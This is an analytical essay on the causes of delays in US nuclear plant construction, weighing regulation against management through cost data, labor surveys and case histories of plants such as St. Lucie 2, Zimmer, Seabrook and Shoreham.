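Management is even harder to measure than regulation. A count of completed reactors is a poor measure of whether managers ordered parts on time or caught design errors early. EIA thought that some combinations of utility, constructor, architect-engineer and vendor might have worked better than others, but there were too many combinations and too few plants to test this. Canterbery suggests that an unusually long construction time may be a sign of a poor project team. That is reasonable, but researchers who infer bad management from a long construction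 time can't then use bad management to explain why construction took so long.

Badly managed projects also faced more new requirements, which delayed them further. Even with good measures of both management and regulation, analysts would have had to decide how much of that further delay to attribute to each.

The EPRI study also included case studies of individual plants, in which construction-related delay averaged 43 months per reactor. About 22 percent of that delay, or 9 months, came from utilities deliberately slowing the work. Redesign and rework accounted for 53 percent, or about 23 months. These causes are more specific than anything in the regressions, but the rework could have been due to new rules or to mistakes.

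EIA concluded that its data could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management. It recommended detailed histories of individual plants to find out why engineers changed particular designs and why crews had to redo particular tasks.

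## Engineering studies of rework and labor

Engineering studies add up the labor, materials and services that went into a plant, so they can show more than a regression can about what work filled the extra months on site. But much of their evidence concerns cost, and cheaper plants aren't always built faster. EIA found that plants cost about 35 percent less per kilowatt when the utility managed construction itself, although it found no clear difference in how long they took to build.

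### Two versions of one plant

Most of this work relies on the Energy Economic Data Base (EEDB), a set of detailed cost estimates for representative rather than real plants. The engineering firm United Engineers and Constructors prepared it for the Department of Energy and updated it regularly from 1978. The ninth edition, *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program*, gives two estimates for the same 1,144-megawatt plant, opening in 1987. The "median experience" estimate reflects typical American construction at the time, while the "better experience" estimate reflects a small group of single-reactor plants that were among the cheapest to build.

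The figures below come from *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The cost breakdown for the median plant is calculated from the paper's percentages, so it may be off by a few million dollars.

| | Better experience | Median experience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months | 26 months |
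| Overnight cost | $1,456 million | $2,529 million | $1,073 million |
| of which factory-made equipment | $518 million | $530 million | $12 million |
| of which labor and materials on site | $387 million | $656 million | $269 million |
| of which indirect costs | $552 million | $1,343 million | $791 million |

The reactor, turbine and other equipment cost almost the same in both versions. About three-quarters of the difference came from indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other support for the work. Most of the rest came from site labor.

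The slower plant also had more people working on it. Forsyth and colleagues put the better plant's average workforce at 1,058, each working 160 hours a month, which comes to about 12 million hours over 72 months. Stewart, Wilkinson and Krellenstein (2026) cite an EEDB figure of 21.9 million direct labor-hours for a plant of this size, and that figure is almost certainly for the median version. If so, the median plant took about 80 percent more labor and had an average workforce of about 1,400. A utility that was short of money, or no longer needed the power so soon, would normally have cut its workforce. The two estimates are therefore weak evidence about economic delay and better evidence about plants that finished late even though their crews were busy.

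### Why costs rose between 1976 and 1987

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, used successive editions of the EEDB to follow one reactor design, a Westinghouse model with four cooling loops, from 1976 to 1987. They split the plant's overnight cost into 61 accounts, each for a component or service, and calculated how much each contributed to the increase:

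account's share = rise in the account's cost ÷ rise in the whole plant's cost

Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase. The largest contributors included engineering work at company offices, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

Indirect costs alone don't establish what slowed construction, because some of them, such as supervisors' salaries, rise when a job takes longer, whatever the reason. Extra engineering hours are a better sign of redesign and additional checking.

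According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, the final edition of the EEDB listed many reasons for the increase. Safety rules and codes had multiplied, and owners and designers had reacted to them. Crews redid work because pipes and equipment got in each other's way, designs kept changing to meet new requirements, or construction had followed too closely behind design. Quality rules were inflexible, inspections preoccupied managers, and all of this lowered morale. Many of these reasons involve regulation, but the list doesn't give the percentage of the increase due to each, and it came from an engineering firm with a stake in the industry.

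Crews also got less done per hour. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured productivity as the volume of steel or concrete installed per hour of labor. Between 1976 and 1987, productivity at the reactor's containment building fell by about 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry as a whole, and it dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

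Halving productivity doubles the labor a job needs, but it doubles the time only if the builder can't add workers. These figures therefore don't translate directly into months of delay.

The decline began before the accident and also affected fossil-fuel plants. *Factors influencing the motivation and productivity of craftsmen and foremen*, a University of Texas study for the Department of Energy, quotes an engineer at the utility Pacific Power and Light who reported that craft productivity at nuclear and fossil-fuel plants had fallen by 4 percent a year since 1970, a rate that would reduce it by about a third in ten years. The combined figure doesn't show how much worse the nuclear plants were, but NRC rules can't explain a decline at fossil-fuel plants.

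### Why repeat plants cost more

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that across 107 US plants, cost more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect later copies of a design to be cheaper, and under one industry guideline, cost should fall by 6 percent with each doubling. The researchers also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that US utilities had built most often. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

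One reason is that "standard" plants had the same reactor, but the rest of each plant could differ from site to site. According to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, many of the excess costs came with delays from last-minute design changes to suit local conditions.

Later copies of a design were built when rules were stricter and productivity was lower, so the comparison doesn't show that repetition made plants more expensive. Any savings from repeating a design were too small to offset the other changes. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berthélemy and Rangel that found standardization had reduced costs in the United States and France.

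### How much of the cost increase came from safety rules

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building to estimate the effect of safety rules. They concluded that about 30 percent of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017 came from safety staff and inspections interfering with construction.

This figure can be a useful rough guide, but it doesn't measure regulation's share of the 1970s slowdown. It covers the direct cost of a structure that made up only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's total cost, and about 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse introduced a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The figure may also be too low, because NRC rules led companies to set up quality assurance programs that slowed the work, and Eash-Gates and colleagues counted their effect as research and development rather than safety interference.

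### How workers lost time

In the late 1970s, University of Texas researchers asked workers at power plant sites how many hours a week they lost, and why. *Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs* (Borcherding and Garner, 1981) drew on questionnaires and interviews with more than 1,300 craft workers and foremen at eleven power plants and a nuclear processing facility. One of the power plants was not nuclear, according to Morton's *Factors Affecting Productivity in the United States Naval Construction Force* (1997), so eleven of the sites were nuclear, including the processing facility. Forsyth and colleagues take slightly different averages from a 1980 version of the survey, which they describe as covering eleven nuclear projects.

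| Cause | Hours lost per week (full survey) | Hours lost per week (1980 version) | Workers who called it a problem (full survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.27 | 6.80 | 62% |
| Rework | 5.70 | Counted separately | 59% |
| Overcrowded work areas | 5.00 | 4.62 | 49% |
| Waiting for tools | 3.80 | 4.28 | 52% |
| Poor coordination between crews | 3.29 | 3.54 | 36% |
| Inspection delays | 2.66 | 2.61 | 41% |
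| Waiting for or receiving instructions | 2.12 | 2.27 | Not calculated |
| Total | 28.84 | 24.12 without rework | |

A typical worker did about 11 hours of productive work in a 40-hour week. Missing materials and tools accounted for about a third of the lost time, rework for a fifth, and inspections for less than a tenth.

The answers identify the immediate cause of each loss, which may not be the underlying one. A pipefitter told to take down a support would often not have known whether the order was due to an NRC bulletin or a drafting mistake. A part might be missing because the supplier was late, or because engineers had just changed the design to require a different part.

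Morton reports that rework was heaviest in the first third of construction and then leveled off. That is a little surprising if late rule changes were the main cause, since crews had more finished work to alter as time went on. But the survey compared plants at different stages, from about 4 percent to about 77 percent complete, and did not follow any of them to the end. It therefore did not cover the last quarter of construction, when the plants begun in 1970–71 accumulated nearly half of their slippage, and it came too early to measure the full effect of the Three Mile Island requirements.

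There is also no matching survey of nuclear sites in the 1960s, so we can't count all the lost hours as part of the slowdown. Morton gave a modified version of the questionnaire to 61 members of the US Navy's construction force, who mostly put up ordinary buildings on military bases. They reported losing 22.3 hours of a 45-hour week, or about half, compared with 72 percent at the power plants. The sample is small and the work was much simpler, but the comparison suggests that much of the lost time was not peculiar to nuclear power.

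Managers could reduce some of these losses fairly quickly. Morton describes a construction project for Conoco and Monsanto that was half finished, late and over budget in December 1979. Workers left the tool rooms without what they needed 47 percent of the time. The managers added clerks, changed purchasing procedures and put more saws around the site, and within eight weeks the figure was below 10 percent. The whole improvement program cost $250,000 and saved an estimated $4 million. Borcherding was one of the consultants who ran it.

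Managers and designers at nuclear projects described similar problems. For *Delays in Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Rad (1979) interviewed 49 design and construction staff from five organizations. They considered the most important factors to be overall coordination, equipment availability, the time between design and construction, and the handling of design changes. Regulation could affect all four, especially the handling of design changes, but so could poor project organization.

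### Dividing up the 26 months

The median EEDB plant took 26 months longer to build than the better one, and Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide that delay among the parties involved. They were mainly interested in how utilities should write contracts, and they call the result a stylized exercise. They allowed for three causes of the delay: crews got less done per hour, crews had to redo work, and equipment arrived late.

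They assumed that crews at the median plant were 75 percent as productive as crews at the better one. This figure comes from a much later project, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, where crews in 2020 and 2021 took 1.3 to 1.4 hours to do work planned to take one hour.

For rework, they multiplied three factors together:

total rework (1.327) = architect-engineer (1.127) × subcontractors (1.063) × unfinished design (1.107)

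A factor of 1.127 means that the architect-engineer's shortcomings added 12.7 percent to the work. Forsyth and colleagues obtained the first two factors by scoring each party's skill on a scale from 0 to 2, with

factor = 1.253 − 0.1266 × score.

They gave the architect-engineer a score of 1.0 and the subcontractors 1.5. They then chose the total, 1.327, so that the calculated cost would match the median plant's. They assigned all of the remainder, the third factor, to the regulator because the NRC often required design changes in that period.

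Lower productivity and rework together multiply the labor needed by 1.327 ÷ 0.75, or 1.77. This is a reassuring result, since the EEDB labor figures suggest an increase of about 80 percent. To convert labor into time, Forsyth and colleagues used a formula from a cost tool developed at Idaho National Laboratory:

construction time = 72 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.77) = 88.6 months

The formula makes 30 percent of the schedule grow in proportion to labor and keeps the rest fixed. It accounts for 16.6 of the 26 extra months. Forsyth and colleagues attributed the other 9.4 months to late deliveries by equipment suppliers.

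They then used the 1980 version of the craft survey to decide who was responsible for the lower productivity. For each cause of lost time, they listed the parties that might have been at fault. For example, only subcontractors could be at fault for missing tools, and only the design and management team for overcrowding, but either the regulator or the design and management team could be at fault for inspection delays. The regulator's share of the lost time was therefore between zero and 11 percent. They took the midpoint of each party's range and scaled the midpoints to add up to 100 percent, which gave the regulator about 5 percent.

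The table converts their percentages into months. "Design and management" covers the reactor vendor, the architect-engineer and the firm managing construction.

| Party | Late deliveries | Rework | Low productivity | Total months | Share of delay | Share of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers | 9.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 40.1% | 11.2% |
| Design and management | 0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 27.8% | 40.6% |
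| Construction subcontractors | 0 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 19.1% | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 13.0% | 22.2% |
| Total | 9.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 26.0 | 100% | 100% |

The regulator accounts for a much larger share of the extra cost than of the delay, and the reverse is true for suppliers. Rework caused 48 percent of the extra cost but only 32 percent of the extra time, because redoing work uses labor and materials. Late deliveries caused 36 percent of the extra time but directly added only 4 percent to the extra cost. Ranking the causes of delay by their cost shares would therefore put them in the wrong order.

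### How much the shares depend on assumptions

The largest share of the delay, the 40 percent attributed to suppliers, has the least evidence behind it. Forsyth and colleagues had no delivery records. They attributed to suppliers the 9.4 months that their other two causes did not explain, so that figure would also include any delay from strikes, lawsuits or lack of money. In CBO's separate count, materials accounted for only 4 percent of slippage, and 8 percent at the six plants that were nearly finished. The craft survey and Rad's interviews suggest that missing materials and equipment were a serious problem, but as Forsyth and colleagues acknowledge, a supplier may be late because the design team changed the order.

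The regulator's 13 percent is also mostly what remains after subtracting the other shares, and it depends on the skill scores. If the architect-engineer and subcontractors were more skilled than Forsyth and colleagues assumed, they were to blame for less of the rework and the regulator for more. The table below shows the results of the study's equations under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Regulator's months | Regulator's share of delay |
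|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors score 1.0 instead of 1.5 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Published scores | 3.4 | 13% |
| Architect-engineer scores 1.5 instead of 1.0 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Published scores, but no rework on factory equipment | 6.1 | 23% |
| Both score 2.0, the maximum | 8.6 | 33% |

The fourth row corrects a mismatch with the EEDB data. Forsyth and colleagues applied the rework factor to factory-made equipment as well as to site work, which made the median plant's equipment 29 percent more expensive than in the EEDB, where equipment cost nearly the same in both plants. If equipment needed no rework, there must have been more rework on site to account for the total cost. That adds to the regulator's remainder and cuts the months left for late deliveries from 9.4 to about 6.

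The division of blame would be debatable even if the scores were right. Forsyth and colleagues note that the design team probably caused some of the rework they assigned to the regulator. But they blamed overcrowding entirely on design and management, although a new regulatory requirement could also cause it by sending several crews back into a room they had already finished.

The calculation also treats the regulator's changes as a fixed amount of extra work, although late plants faced more of them. If each month on site brought 0.3 months of added work, as in the earlier example, about 8 of the 26 extra months would come from rule changes that arrived during those months.

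A more serious limitation is that both plants opened in 1987, so the better plant was also built under the rules of the 1970s and 1980s. The 72-month baseline therefore includes any delay those rules caused at both plants, and the 26-month gap excludes it.

Utilities first expected plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to take 52 months. If the median plant would have taken that long under the rules of the late 1960s, it actually took 46 months longer. Regulation accounts for 23.4 of those 46 months, or about half, if stricter rules caused all of the first 20, and for 3.4 months, or 7 percent, if they caused none of the 20. Both results are consistent with the 13 percent that Forsyth and colleagues calculated.

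The shared burden was probably substantial, though the evidence again concerns cost. Dawson and Sabharwall (2017), in *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers*, estimated that strict nuclear quality standards account for 23 percent of a plant's concrete cost and 41 percent of its steel cost. Some of that extra quality would be necessary in any safe reactor. But the better plant suggests that some utilities could finish in about six years under the rules of the time, so those rules alone did not make eight years unavoidable.

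## Histories of individual plants

Florida Power & Light built the large St. Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, while the NRC was rewriting its rules after Three Mile Island. It is a useful comparison for four projects that went badly: Diablo Canyon in California, Zimmer in Ohio, Seabrook in New Hampshire and Shoreham in New York.

Case histories can show the order of events and how one problem led to another, which averages hide, but not how often a problem occurred. These plants, including St. Lucie 2, are well known because they were extreme. *Direct Testimony of William B. Derrickson* (2011) reproduces an NRC list from June 1982 of the actual or expected time from the start of construction to fuel loading at 29 plants. The median was 109 months, and St. Lucie 2 had the shortest time, at 71. Ehrlich's count of 84 reactors is a better guide to how common each kind of delay was.

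In the timelines below, "building" ends when the owner is ready to load fuel. "Waiting" means the plant is ready or nearly ready but the owner lacks permission to run it.

### St. Lucie 2

| Dates | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1973 – May 1977 | Licensing (49 months) | The AEC and then the NRC reviewed the application. Crews dug foundations from June to October 1976, when a federal court stopped them. |
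| June 1977 – April 1983 | Building (70 months) | A hurricane damaged the plant in September 1979. |
| April – June 1983 | Loading and testing | The first chain reaction came on June 2 and the full-power license on June 10. |
| August 1983 | Commercial operation | |

Derrickson managed this project for the utility and had good reason to present it favorably, but the main dates agree with Global Energy Monitor's *St. Lucie nuclear power plant*. The "six years" starts at the construction permit. Construction took a little over seven years from the first excavation, including eight months when a court had stopped work because the NRC had not compared the site with enough real alternatives. The project took more than ten years from the application, which was an ordinary total lead time despite the short construction time.

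The utility used the years before the permit to get ahead on design and purchasing. By May 1977, engineers had finished about 75 percent of the design as then planned, compared with the usual 30 to 35 percent, and suppliers had delivered 40 percent of the engineered materials. This was possible because St. Lucie 2 was nearly a copy of St. Lucie 1, which had opened in 1976. The engineers reviewed about 1,000 changes made to the first reactor and adopted about 350 in the new design. They also scheduled pipe supports to arrive 18 months before crews needed them, so crews could install the supports before the pipes.

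*Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984), an NRC staff report to Congress, attributes much of St. Lucie 2's speed to planning during a nine-month licensing delay. It also suggests that the regulatory process may not have caused the delays at other plants, since St. Lucie 2 went through the same process.

By Global Energy Monitor's dates, St. Lucie 1 took 78 months from the start of construction to commercial operation, and St. Lucie 2 took 74. The second reactor was only four months faster, even though it had a finished plant to copy, an experienced team and a far more complete design. Derrickson counts nearly 1,000 new regulatory requirements during its construction. If these had added no work, the second reactor should have been much quicker to build than the first. More likely, good preparation made up for the time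 the new rules added.

The utility also had to persuade the NRC that it would finish on time. In 1980, the NRC used a statistical model of earlier plants, along with site visits, to predict that St. Lucie 2 would load fuel in December 1983, 13 months after the utility's own date. The NRC scheduled its safety reviews by such predictions, so a plant finished ahead of the forecast could have stood idle waiting for its review. After senior executives argued for the earlier date, the NRC accepted it and finished reviewing the safety analysis in nine months. Derrickson says the same step had taken 19 to 21 months before Three Mile Island.

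A faster builder could have shortened the 70 months of construction. The utility also expected to lose 13 weeks to the hurricane, which was bad luck, although a plant that opened sooner would have been less exposed to the storm. Faster engineers might have answered the regulator's questions sooner, since the utility amended its first safety analysis 44 times. But they couldn't have prevented the court's order, which concerned a study the government had failed to do.

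### Diablo Canyon

| Dates | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1968 – about 1975 | Building (84 months) | Crews completed the main piping of the first reactor and tested it under pressure. |
| About 1975 – September 1981 | Rebuilding and waiting | The utility strengthened the plant against a newly recognized earthquake fault. The NRC then reviewed the fault again and paused licensing after Three Mile Island. |
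| September 1981 – April 1984 | Rechecking and waiting (31 months) | The NRC issued a low-power license, then suspended it when design errors came to light. |
| April – November 1984 | Testing and waiting | The reactor ran at low power while the NRC and a court considered the full-power license. |
| May 1985 | Commercial operation | |

Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Diablo Canyon, was not especially slow at first. It took 84 months to reach the pressure test, in which workers fill the reactor's piping with cold water, compared with an average of 95 months for the 12 plants on another list in Derrickson's exhibits. At St. Lucie 2, workers loaded fuel about a year after this test. With the same interval, Diablo Canyon's first reactor would have been ready for fuel in about 1976, eight years before it started up.

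Oil company geologists described the offshore Hosgri fault in 1971, three years after the AEC issued the construction permit. The NRC eventually required the utility to show that the plant could withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the fault. Engineers had to recalculate the loads on equipment and structures already in place, and then strengthen many of them.

In September 1981, within days of getting its low-power license, the utility found that some of these calculations were wrong. The site's two reactors are largely mirror images, and engineers had used a diagram of one to calculate the earthquake loads on the other. The NRC suspended the license that November and required an independent check of the design, which found more errors.

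The fault therefore delayed the plant twice, first because it required a redesign and then because engineers made mistakes in the redesign. Altman and colleagues conclude that the root problem was poor management of the design process at a time of extensive changes. They found that the utility had otherwise done well as designer and construction manager.

Better engineering could have prevented the 1981 errors or caught them earlier. Faster engineering could also have shortened the recheck, although the independent reviewers and the NRC would still have needed time for their own checks. It's less clear whether faster construction would have helped with the fault. If the utility had finished by 1971, the reactor might have been running when the geologists published their findings. The utility would have earned money from it sooner, but it would have had to strengthen a radioactive plant, and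 the public would have been exposed to the risk in the meantime. A thorough seabed survey before 1968 would have been more useful than faster construction.

The last delay came from a federal appeals court, not the builder. The NRC voted to allow full power in August 1984, but the court blocked the license until the end of October.

### Zimmer

| Dates | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1972 – November 1982 | Building (121 months) | The NRC fined the utility in 1981 over its quality program. |
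| November 1982 – January 1984 | Stopped (14 months) | The NRC halted all safety-related construction. |
| January 1984 | Abandoned as a nuclear plant | The owners decided to convert it to burn coal. |
| 1991 | Opened as a coal plant | |

In January 1981, Zimmer's main owner, Cincinnati Gas and Electric, expected to finish the plant by November. But the NRC was receiving allegations of bad workmanship, and its investigators found false quality records and harassment of quality inspectors. The NRC fined the company $200,000. A year later, when the company said the plant was about 97 percent complete, the NRC stopped all safety-related construction.

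Much of the plant may have been sound, but the company couldn't prove it. Crews at a nuclear plant must record who made each important weld, what material they used, and who inspected it. If the records are missing or unreliable, someone has to examine the weld again, which may mean removing insulation, equipment or concrete. By late 1983, the owners had spent roughly $1.7 billion and expected that finishing the plant could cost about as much again.

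If Zimmer had been built twice as fast in the same way, it would have reached the same impasse in 1977 or 1978, assuming the NRC had noticed. The builder could have avoided the order to stop by checking and recording the work properly as it was done. Zimmer would still have faced some delay, because a licensing board had found its emergency plans inadequate by July 1982. That problem was probably fixable, and it was not why the owners gave up on nuclear power.

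### The NRC's study of construction quality

Zimmer was one of five projects whose problems led Congress to order the study by Altman and colleagues, usually known as NUREG-1055. The others were Diablo Canyon, Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland in Michigan and South Texas. NRC staff and contractors studied three of the five, along with three projects with no known major problems. For Zimmer, they relied on a review by an outside firm, Torrey Pines Technology. They ran out of time to study Midland fully.

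| Project | Major quality problems | Experience of the project team |
|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill | Yes | The utility's first nuclear plant. It managed construction itself and hired a civil contractor that was new to that role. |
| South Texas | Yes | The utility's first. One firm designed, managed and built the plant, but it had previously worked on nuclear plants only as a constructor. |
| Zimmer | Yes | The utility's first. The firm managing construction had never built a commercial nuclear plant. |
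| Diablo Canyon | Yes, in design | The utility owned one small reactor, but had never designed a nuclear plant or managed its construction. |
| St. Lucie 2 | No | The utility's fourth reactor, with the same main contractor as St. Lucie 1. |
| Vogtle, Georgia | No | The utility already had two reactors and hired experienced contractors. |
| Palo Verde, Arizona | No | The utility's first, but it recruited experienced staff and hired Bechtel to design and build the plant. |

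Altman and colleagues concluded that the quality problems arose mainly because some utilities did not control their projects effectively. Several had built coal- or oil-fired plants on time and expected a nuclear plant to be much the same. One chief executive called the company's first reactor "just another tea kettle". These utilities tended to assign too few experienced people, run the project from headquarters and rely on contractors they knew from earlier work. Workmanship was sometimes poor, but the researchers attributed this mostly to bad management, since even a skilled welder can't do good work without the right materials or if the design keeps changing.

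They traced some of the inexperience to the boom in orders in the early 1970s, when experienced people were scarce. A new owner often had to choose between the "fourth or fifth team" of an established nuclear firm and the best team of a firm that had never done the job. The industry as a whole had more experience by then, but it was spread over many more projects, which could help explain why plants begun around that time took longer to build.

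The study also criticized the NRC. Before issuing a construction permit, the agency examined the plant's technical design but paid little attention to whether the utility could manage the job. It inspected construction sites only occasionally until it began stationing inspectors at them. Its inspectors gave operating plants priority, followed by construction and then design, and they often checked paperwork instead of the finished work. Each inspector saw a few isolated faults, and nobody combined their findings. The NRC was also slower to act against plants under construction than against operating ones, reasoning that a reactor without fuel couldn't harm the public and that testing would reveal any serious problem before the plant opened.

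This leniency probably made the eventual delays worse. An inspector who finds bad welding in the second year of construction can have the crew retrained and a few welds redone, but by the tenth year the same fault may run through the whole plant. In several cases, the NRC learned how serious the problems were only when it sent a full team of inspectors, often after outsiders had made allegations. Stricter supervision at the start would have meant more work for everyone, but it might have saved years at Zimmer.

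Altman and colleagues also acknowledge that the NRC had failed to foresee how a growing number of regulatory and design changes could overwhelm and demoralize even competent managers. So although they emphasize management, changing rules may also have caused delays. How many changes a project could handle depended on the strength of its team, and even a weak team might have coped with a stable design.

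The study has several weaknesses. It covers four of the five notorious projects but only three of about sixty others. The researchers knew which projects had gone badly before they looked for reasons, and the NRC had an interest in how much of the blame fell on utilities. The study also examined quality rather than speed. It counted Vogtle as a success, even though the plant's first reactor took almost 11 years to build.

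Inexperience also explains only part of the trouble. The researchers point out that every owner of the roughly 80 reactors then operating had once been a first-time builder. Midland's owner already had two reactors and hired Bechtel, one of the most experienced firms. Midland still ran into trouble, partly because the owner took over management work that Bechtel had done on the earlier plants. Early in 1984, a licensing board refused an operating license for Byron in Illinois because of its quality program, although the owner, Commonwealth Edison, had been running reactors for years. The study left Byron out because the case was still before the NRC.

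The researchers chose Palo Verde because it seemed to contradict their theory. They concluded that the utility had made up for its inexperience by hiring people who had built reactors before and by setting up a separate nuclear division. The utility took less care in preparing to run the plant. It initially put an executive who had experience only with fossil-fuel plants in charge of operations, and start-up was delayed. After the researchers' visit, NRC inspectors found problems serious enough for the agency to propose fines, mostly over start-up work. This supports the researchers' point about experience, but it also shows that their list of successes was provisional.

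### Seabrook

| Dates | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 – October 1986 | Building, with stoppages (123 months) | Disputes over cooling water stopped work in 1977 and 1978. A shortage of cash stopped it again in 1984. |
| October 1986 – March 1990 | Waiting (41 months) | Workers loaded fuel, but Massachusetts would not take part in emergency planning. The main owner went bankrupt in January 1988. |
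| August 1990 | Commercial operation | |

Seabrook's early stoppages came from one government agency reversing its own decisions. The owners planned to cool the plant with seawater drawn in and returned through long tunnels. The regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the plan, then withdrew its approval in November 1976. The head of the EPA restored the approval in June 1977, a federal court set that decision aside in February 1978, and the agency approved the plan again in August. The NRC's construction permit depended on the cooling system, so work stopped for about half of 1977 and for a few weeks in the summer of 1978.

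These stoppages account for well under a year of the ten years of building, although restarting a large site also takes time. Management and money problems seem to explain most of the rest. Derrickson moved from St. Lucie to take charge of Seabrook in 1984 and found more than 10,000 people working on a project whose completion date slipped every year. Its managers and engineers were split between the site and four other cities. He cut the workforce and moved almost everyone to the site, and the plant was ready for fuel about two years later. Craft workers put in 35 million hours at Seabrook, compared with 16 million at St. Lucie 2. Seabrook is a larger reactor, but it still took about 50% more craft labor per megawatt.

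The completed plant then needed emergency plans for everyone living within about 10 miles, including residents of six Massachusetts towns. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for those towns. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that it could approve a plan written by the utility if state or local governments would not cooperate. Preparing such a plan, testing it and defending it at hearings still took until 1990.

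Derrickson puts the cost of completing the plant at $4.8 billion. At 10 percent interest, the wait cost the owners about $40 million a month, or more than $1.6 billion over 41 months. New Hampshire law barred the main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, from charging customers for the plant until it was running. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, the first large private utility to do so since the Great Depression.

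A better builder might have avoided most of the wait as well as much of the construction time. If building had taken 70 months, as at St. Lucie 2, Seabrook would have been ready for fuel in May 1982, more than four years before Massachusetts refused to take part. But the state might have objected earlier if the plant had been closer to opening, so some of the wait might have remained. Faster construction would not have prevented the stoppages over cooling water.

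### Shoreham

| Dates | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 – April 1973 | Planning and licensing | The utility announced the plant in 1965. |
| April 1973 – December 1984 | Building (140 months) | Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning in February 1983. An emergency generator failed that August. |
| December 1984 – April 1989 | Waiting (52 months) | The reactor ran only at low power, for tests. |
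| 1989 | Abandoned | Shareholders agreed to give up the plant. |

Published accounts often give Shoreham a longer construction time than it had. *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, puts it at 19 years, which must include much of the planning. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1965, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham Nuclear Power*. The NRC issued the construction permit on April 12, 1973, according to its records.

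Construction still took twice as long as at St. Lucie 2, a reactor of almost the same size. New York's utility commission ruled in 1985 that mismanagement had caused about $1.4 billion of the cost. Suppliers caused some of the trouble. In August 1983, the crankshaft of one of the plant's emergency diesel generators broke during a test, and the company had to repair the generators and defend their reliability at a hearing.

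By then, the dispute that ended the project had begun. Suffolk County had worked with the company on emergency planning for years, but in February 1983 its legislature decided that no plan could protect people living near the plant. Long Island is narrow, and anyone east of Shoreham would have had to drive toward the reactor to leave the island by road. The county asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". New York State took the same position. In July 1982, the NRC had expected licensing to delay Shoreham by only five months.

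LILCO responded with a plan that its own employees would carry out. Suffolk County and the State of New York argued that the company had no legal authority to do some of what the plan required, such as directing traffic on public roads. A licensing board ruled against parts of the plan in April 1985, and the company appealed. Federal agencies scheduled a full emergency drill for February 13, 1986, according to a letter from the Department of Justice to the county's chief executive. The case continued for another three years.

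The dispute was now about emergency planning, which a builder could not fix. New safety equipment or better records would not have widened the roads or changed the county's position. Even if LILCO had started building after February 1983 and finished in a single day, it would still have needed an emergency plan that the county and state refused to support.

However, a faster builder starting in 1973 could have avoided the problem. At the pace of St. Lucie 2, Shoreham would have been ready for fuel in February 1979, a month before Three Mile Island and four years before the county withdrew. The county could still have turned against the plant later, but it would have been asking the NRC to close a working reactor that customers depended on, instead of declining to help open a new one.

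In April 1989, the NRC voted 4 to 0 to grant Shoreham a full-power license. It was the first American plant to receive one on the basis of a utility's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. LILCO had promised not to use the license until its shareholders voted on whether to scrap the plant. Six weeks before the NRC's vote, the company had agreed to sell the $5.5 billion reactor to New York State for one dollar, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, and the state later dismantled it.

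## Other countries and later US licensing reforms

Japan, France and South Korea built reactors much like the American ones, in several cases starting from American designs, and usually built them faster.

| Country and plants | Construction time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 56 months on average | Benson |
| Japan, 58 reactors begun 1960–2004 | About 48 months on average | Pielke |
| South Korea, reactors just before its APR-1400 design | About 50–58 months | Pielke |
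| South Korea, APR-1400 reactors | 72–79 months | Pielke |
| France, begun before 1980 | 74 months on average | Benson |
| France, begun in 1980 or later | 108 months on average | Benson |
| World | 89 months on average | Benson |
| United States, begun 1970–71 | 132 months on average | EIA |

These figures measure construction time differently. Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) counts from the first concrete for the foundations to commercial operation, and excludes any time when work stopped completely. EIA counted from the start of site work and included stoppages, which makes the American plants look somewhat slower. Even if that added two years, the American plants would still have taken nearly twice as long as Japanese ones. Japan's construction times also stayed steady from the 1970s to the 1990s, close to the 40 to 60 months that Pielke gives for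 American plants completed in the 1960s.

Part of Japan's advantage came from settling disputes before construction. Utilities generally built only where the community had agreed to host a plant, and the central government offered generous payments to towns, farmers and fishermen. Utilities often withdrew proposals that met resistance. Benson cites Aldrich's finding that nearly half of Japan's attempts to site plants failed. These failures don't appear in construction times, so the comparison understates how hard it was to get a reactor built in Japan.

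France relied more on force, including police action, expropriation of land and limits on public participation. American governments used neither force nor much compensation, and local opponents kept many legal and political ways to obstruct a plant. A county or state could still refuse to cooperate after the owner had spent billions of dollars, as happened at Shoreham and Seabrook.

### Standard designs, single utilities and steady orders

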